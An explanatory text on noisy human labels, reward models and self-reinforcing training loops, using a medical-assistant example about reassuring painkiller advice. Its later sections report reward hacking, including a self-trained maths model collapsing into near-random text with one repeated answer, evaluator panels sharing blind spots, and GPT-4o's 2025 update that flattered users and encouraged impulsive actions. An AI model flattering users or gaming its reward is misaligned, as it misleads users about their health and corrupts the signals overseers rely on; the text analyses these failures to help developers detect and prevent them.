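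| Labels per case | Cases covered | Wrong after majority vote | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 90 | 36 bits |
| Three | 100 | 22 | 25 bits |
| Five | 60 | 10 | 22 bits |

For training a reward model, collecting one label on each of many cases is usually better here, because the model can average out random errors across similar cases. Keeping the vote counts, so that a 3–0 vote carries more weight than a 2–1 vote, raises the second row to 31 bits, still less than 36.

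Repeated labels are more useful when there are no new hard cases to label, or when each label has to be right on its own, as in a test set. Developers need fewer labels if they ask for a third opinion only when the first two differ. This gives the same result as a majority of three, with an average of 2.42 labels per hard case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) used this approach to review answers that graders had rejected. Two physics PhD students gave different verdicts on 56 of 196 questions, and a third review settled each disagreement.

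All these figures depend on errors being independent. Suppose 20 of the 100 hard cases contain a trap that every crowd worker misses, such as an early mention of kidney disease, and workers are wrong on 12.5% of the others. Each worker is still wrong 30% of the time, but a majority of 11 would be wrong on about 20 cases, nearly all of them traps, compared with eight if errors were independent. A pharmacist who is wrong on 10% of the cases would do better than the 11 workers when there are traps and slightly worse when errors are independent. The cost would be about the same if a pharmacist charges ten times as much as a worker.

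### Estimating who is reliable

Huang and colleagues estimate each annotator's reliability by fitting a table that gives the probability of each label (A, B or a tie) for each possible true preference. The table can show, for instance, that someone often calls a tie when one response is clearly better.

On MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators, this changed many of the combined labels. Ties rose from 12% to 29% of pairs, and the method leaves ties out of training. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with DPO.

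| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary combined votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Without pairs on which annotators felt least sure | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Reliability estimates and agreement weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the reliability estimates, but part of it may have come from dropping more near-ties, because Huang and colleagues didn't compare their method with random removal of the same number of pairs. The gains were also less consistent for a stronger Qwen policy, whose Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method also needs enough labels from each person, because its estimates were unreliable for people who had labelled only a few pairs.

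### Filtering pairs without asking again

With only one label per pair, developers can't compare votes. SelectiveRM, a method by Pan and colleagues, instead compares each label with the reward model's predictions for texts of similar meaning. It matches labels to predictions, with a penalty that grows with the difference in meaning and the difference in score. It has to match only a set fraction of the data, so it leaves out the labels that fit worst. Pan and colleagues report better results than earlier methods for noisy labels.

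Filtering can also remove the labels that developers most need. If labellers usually prefer reassuring answers to questions about painkillers, the pharmacist's label favouring a warning about ibuprofen will conflict with the labels on similar cases and look like noise. The paper's guarantee limits the error only on the cases the filter keeps, so it doesn't cover useful labels that the filter removes. Developers also have to choose what fraction to keep, and estimates of noise in a single dataset can differ widely.

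*PLC-DPO* (2026) distinguishes reversed labels from pairs that contain no useful preference, and finds that most earlier methods leave this distinction unclear. A reversed label should be corrected, but flipping the label on two equally good poems only replaces one arbitrary choice with another. *CleanRM* (2026) trains on noisy labels and a small set of clean ones. It lets the error rate vary between pairs, because people readily agree that an answer has ignored an instruction but may disagree about how best to comfort someone. The pharmacist could supply the clean labels, as long as they include some hard cases.

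### More time for hard cases

Extra votes and filters can't recover information that people never had time to notice. Gleave and Irving describe an early attempt by Ziegler and colleagues to train a summariser on 60,000 comparisons, which produced a model that mostly copied the opening sentences of each article. Ziegler and colleagues blamed time pressure. Copied sentences are accurate, so labellers could choose them to quickly avoid rewarding false summaries. More labels collected in the same way would also have taught the model to copy.

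A later team collected its comparisons more carefully and, with fewer than 100,000 of them, trained a model whose summaries beat human-written ones. Other things had changed too, so the careful labelling may not fully explain the result. The labelling was also expensive. Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person over four years of full-time work.

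Developers can limit the extra time spent on labelling by giving it only to the cases that need it. Labelling all 1,000 cases in the pool once leaves 75 errors, 30 of them on the hard cases. If a pharmacist who is wrong on 10% of hard cases labels all 100 of them instead, the total falls to 55. Having the pharmacist label 100 easy cases would remove at most five errors.

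## How a feedback loop reinforces its own mistakes

Skewed data and wrong labels can do harm within a single round of labelling. But the policy also generates the answers for the next round, so a mistake can grow from round to round even if every human label is correct.

### From 2% to 53% in four rounds

Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers cheerfully reassure users who need a warning. The reward model overrates these answers with high confidence, so a rule that selects uncertain cases never sends them to a pharmacist for review. Each round of training then raises the ratio of these answers to all others.

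The training objective determines how fast the odds rise. If developers measure drift by KL divergence, the policy that maximises average score − β × drift multiplies the odds by

e^(g/β)

where g is how much higher the reward model scores cheerful answers than the others. If g equals β, the odds rise by a factor of e, or about 2.72, in every round.

| Round | Odds | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
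| Start | 0.020 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.055 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.151 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.410 | 29% |
| 4 | 1.114 | 53% |

If a pharmacist read 100 randomly chosen answers after round one, about five would be cheerful assurances, and the chance of finding at least one would be over 99%. If the pharmacist instead read 100 answers chosen for their uncertainty, none would be cheerful assurances.

The growth also depends on which policy the developers measure drift from. In the example, they measure it from the previous round's policy, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If they always measured it from the original policy, the same overrating would multiply the original odds by e only once and the share would stay at 5%, but this would limit improvements as much as mistakes.

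### Training on a model's own majority vote

When nobody has the right answers, developers can have the policy answer each question many times, treat its most common answer as correct, and reward the answers that match it. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* on a maths model with 7 billion weights, using 32 answers per question. On two of three problem sets, the model's best test scores matched those from training with the right answers.

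The third set had about 17,400 harder problems. The model improved just as fast at first, but its test scores peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end, it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. That behaviour earns the highest possible reward because the answers always match.

More votes don't solve the problem. The table shows how often the majority is wrong on a question with two possible answers.

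| Chance that a single answer is right | 5 votes | 33 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 12% | 2% |
| 40% | 68% | 88% | 98% |

Wang and colleagues distinguish between errors caused by taking too few votes and errors caused by the model favouring a wrong answer. Taking more votes reduces the first kind but makes the second more certain. Their method trains more cautiously on questions where the votes are split, and it matched or beat the best rival method in 24 of 30 comparisons. Without outside information, it can't distinguish a large majority for a wrong answer from a large majority for the right one.

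When the majority answer is wrong, training also makes that majority larger by rewarding the answers that match it. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. This fits the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw on the hardest of their three problem sets.

### Why wrong votes are often harmless

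*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why this kind of training can work despite wrong labels. A question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, because the other questions in the batch adjust the same weights. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly if they push the weights in a common direction. A hundred equal pushes in the same direction add up to a hundred times one push, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated.

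To test this, they took correct labels and flipped up to 30% of them at random. The update became smaller but kept its direction. It lost that direction when they flipped the same share by a single rule that targeted the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. The majority vote's errors were about as unrelated to one another as random errors. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, yet the update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

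The reward model's bias toward cheerful answers is the harmful kind of error because it pushes the same way on every question about painkillers. In the same experiments, a learned reward model gave a less accurate direction than the majority vote.

Wilson and colleagues compared single updates, and over a full run, training with the right answers still performed better. They expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, or when a model returns to the same questions until its errors build up. But repetition can't explain the collapse on the harder problem set, because at 16 problems per step, the collapse began before the model had seen every problem once. The small batches may have contributed, since one of Wilson and colleagues' models needed about 50 questions before the shared, correct direction dominated, although errors also average out over successive steps.

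### Breaking the loop

*When Self-Belief Misleads* provides direct evidence that wrong labels cause the collapse. When the researchers removed only the wrong majority labels from training, the model's performance stayed stable. They then tried using correct labels for 20% of the questions. The scores are averages across six maths tests for a model with 4 billion weights.

| Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
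| Majority votes only | 32.0% |
| 20% correct, chosen at random | 32.2% |
| 20% correct, chosen where votes were most divided | 31.5% |
| 20% correct, chosen using the answer key | 35.0% |
| 20% correct, chosen by CARE | 37.1% |
| All correct | 41.1% |

Supplying correct labels for random or uncertain questions hardly helped, because the model still trained on majority votes for the other 80% of questions. Both ways of choosing questions worked better when the researchers discarded those votes and trained on the correct labels alone.

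The fourth row shows what labelling can achieve with an ideal choice of questions, those where the correct label would change the advantages most. Suppose five of eight answers give the same wrong dose and the other three are right. The majority vote rewards the wrong five and penalises the right three, so the correct label reverses every advantage. If the other three are wrong too, the correct label reduces every advantage to zero, which is half as large a change.

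CARE, the paper's own method, has to predict this change without the answer key, using features such as answer length and how the votes are split. It did better than the ideal choice because it also filters the remaining questions, keeping only the majority votes it rates as most reliable.

Shafayat and colleagues found three remedies that need few or no correct answers. The first is to take all the majority votes from the original model before training. Some labels were still wrong, but their errors could no longer grow, and training was much more stable with comparable results. The second is to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse. Developers can identify these problems without an answer key by how strongly the votes agree. The third is to stop training when performance peaks, a point they located using correct answers for 1% of the problems. AERO,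 the routing system that splits labels between an oracle and a committee, breaks the loop at a different point, since Singhal and colleagues never train its reward models on model-written labels.

The problem also occurs in supervised training. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small model that reads product images and text lost accuracy after supervised training on the majority vote of its own seven answers to each question. The researchers suggest that the answers were too similar for the vote to correct mistakes.

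### Judges that share a blind spot

Using several machine judges protects against mistakes peculiar to one judge, but not against mistakes they all make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part specific to that judge. Averaging the scores reduces the specific errors but leaves the shared one. Disagreement among the judges reflects only the specific errors, so close agreement doesn't mean that the average is right.

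Three judges might give the cheerful ibuprofen answer 7, 8 and 9 out of 10. The answer might deserve an 8, or it might deserve a 3 because all three judges overrate reassurance by five points. No calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish these cases, because the scores are the same in both.

The number of independent judges that a panel of J judges is worth is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In one test, four judges from three model families were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1.8. The estimate may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another machine judge, and that judge's mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

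Training makes shared errors more damaging because it selects for high scores. If a system picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the panel overrates the chosen answer by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the panel's average error. With v = 1, this limit is 1.2 points for two answers and 2.6 for 32. The formula assumes the errors have no extreme outliers and the panel isn't biased on the question as a whole.

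A panel can still be better than one judge. On school maths questions with 32 candidate answers each, five judges together picked a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining their scores clearly beat a plain average. But the plain average picked a right answer on only 10% of the questions, although about 37% had a right answer among the candidates. The policy that wrote the answers was very weak, so these figures may not carry over to stronger policies.

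Afrin and Shihab also ran a small pilot to test whether training on the questions where judges disagree most gives a better policy than training on random ones. Over three pairs of runs, the policies trained on high-disagreement questions scored an average of 0.023 points higher on another judge's scale, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. This result is too uncertain to show whether choosing questions this way helps.

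The pilot also lacked several controls that its designers had planned. They didn't match the two sets of questions for length, initial score or the size of the training updates, so even a clear advantage could have come from one of those differences rather than from disagreement. They also didn't test a more cautious way of combining the judges' scores or have people evaluate the results.

Finding a shared error requires information from outside the panel, such as a pharmacist's verdict or a program that checks the answer. A judge from another model family may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab compared two such judges and found that their scores correlated at 0.42 on maths questions but −0.21 on open-ended ones, where an outside check is hardest to get.

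### When users reward flattery

People can share a blind spot too. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes in the update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

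A made-up example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If the ratings have a weight of 10%, the honest answer leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. At a weight of 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. The preference reverses at a weight of one third, so a policy can look fine through several small increases in the weight and then start to favor flattery.

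Optimising for approval is especially risky when users can't judge the answer. A patient may give the cheerful ibuprofen answer a thumbs-up and never connect it with kidney trouble weeks later. Training then favours answers that earn approval, whether or not the advice is sound.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Both the trial and the thumbs ratings depended on what users liked, so the trial wasn't an independent check on the ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the new version.

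The account covers one update that made several changes at once, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed or whether the flattery would have grown. But if the update had stayed in place, the next ratings would have come from conversations with the more flattering model. OpenAI has since said it will test for flattery before releases and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when measured results look good.

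### When only what is looked at gets recorded

Predictive policing provides a clear mathematical example of a runaway loop. Some police forces use software that uses records of past crime to predict where crime will happen. Officers then patrol those areas, and the crimes they discover become new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls.

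1. The urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B, one for each recorded crime.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. Its colour decides which area an officer visits.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the patrols should split evenly, but the urn settles on a split that depends on chance and on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. The outcome is worse when the rates differ slightly. If a visit has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, the share of patrols sent to area B approaches 100%, although its fair share would be about 52%.

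This happens because the number of crimes recorded in an area depends on both its crime rate and how often officers visit. If area B gets 90% of the visits, it produces about 91% of the new records, and its share keeps rising.

Reports from residents help because they don't depend on where officers go. Suppose reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect the true crime rates. In the 10% and 11% example, area A then gets 46.4% of patrols, close to its fair share of 47.6%. If the rates are 10% and 20%, area A gets 27% when it should get 33%. The reports stop the runaway growth but leave a bias, which is larger when the areas' crime rates differ more.

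The remedy is to discount records from places that officers visit often. If officers go to area A 90% of the time and area B 10% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. If the crime rates are equal, the two areas then contribute equally. Active learning achieves the same effect with weights of 1/p, where p is the chance of a visit.

Ensign and colleagues tested this correction in simulations based on two areas of Oakland, California. Without it, the urn model eventually sent every patrol to one area, whereas with it the patrols settled near the right share of 57%. The correction also worked on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, though its predictions stayed noisy. These results assume that discoveries reflect the true crime rates, but real crime records are often less reliable.

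The assistant's developers could create the same loop by having pharmacists check answers on whichever topics have the most recorded errors. If 11% of answers about blood thinners and 10% of answers about painkillers are wrong, nearly all the checking will eventually go to blood thinners. The developers can avoid this by dividing the number of errors found on each topic by the number of answers checked, as long as every topic still gets some checks.

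### When a loop corrects itself

A loop corrects itself if independent labels remove an error faster than training spreads it. The cheerful answers example can show how much this speed matters. Suppose accurate scores would put cheerful answers β below the others, but the reward model initially puts them β above. After each round, labels from pharmacists remove a fixed fraction of the remaining scoring error. The table shows the share of cheerful answers.

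| Error removed per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 13% | 53% | 96% |
| 10% | 5% | 11% | 27% | 39% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

In the middle row, the share of dangerous answers climbs to 39% after the seventh round before the loop corrects itself and the share falls. Removing half the error each round stops the growth almost immediately.

In practice, the fraction wouldn't stay fixed. As the cheerful answers spread, random checks find more of them, about five in every 100 after round one and 29 after round three, so correction speeds up along with the harm. People who deliberately look for failures may find the error while it is still rare.

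The labels also have to come from a source that doesn't share the error. Another machine judge that rewards reassurance would confirm the cheerful answers, and so would a patient's thumbs-up. Correct labels may still not be enough if the policy keeps training on many more wrong ones, as in the experiments that mixed 20% correct labels with majority votes.

### Warning signs

The most useful warning sign is a training score that rises while an independent measure falls. When Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed, the reward it gave itself and its KL divergence from the original model both rose sharply as its test accuracy dropped. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, win rates under a weak judge often passed 90% even as policies lost their general abilities.

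An earlier sign is falling accuracy in the model-written labels, which declined steadily before performance collapsed in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. Developers can track this accuracy by hiding the correct answers to a small random set of questions from the model and checking its labels against them each round. Rising agreement among the model's answers is a bad sign if label accuracy isn't rising too. Another bad sign is the model giving the same final answer to unrelated questions.

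Developers can also count how often particular kinds of answer appear, such as medical answers without a warning. A program can often do the counting, so this method needs few human labels. Reliably detecting the first rise in the example, from 2% to 5%, would take about 500 random answers from each round. Comparing the starting policy with round two, when the share has reached 13%, would take only about 90 from each. A change in the count doesn't show whether the new answers are better or worse, so a pharmacist still has to read some of them.
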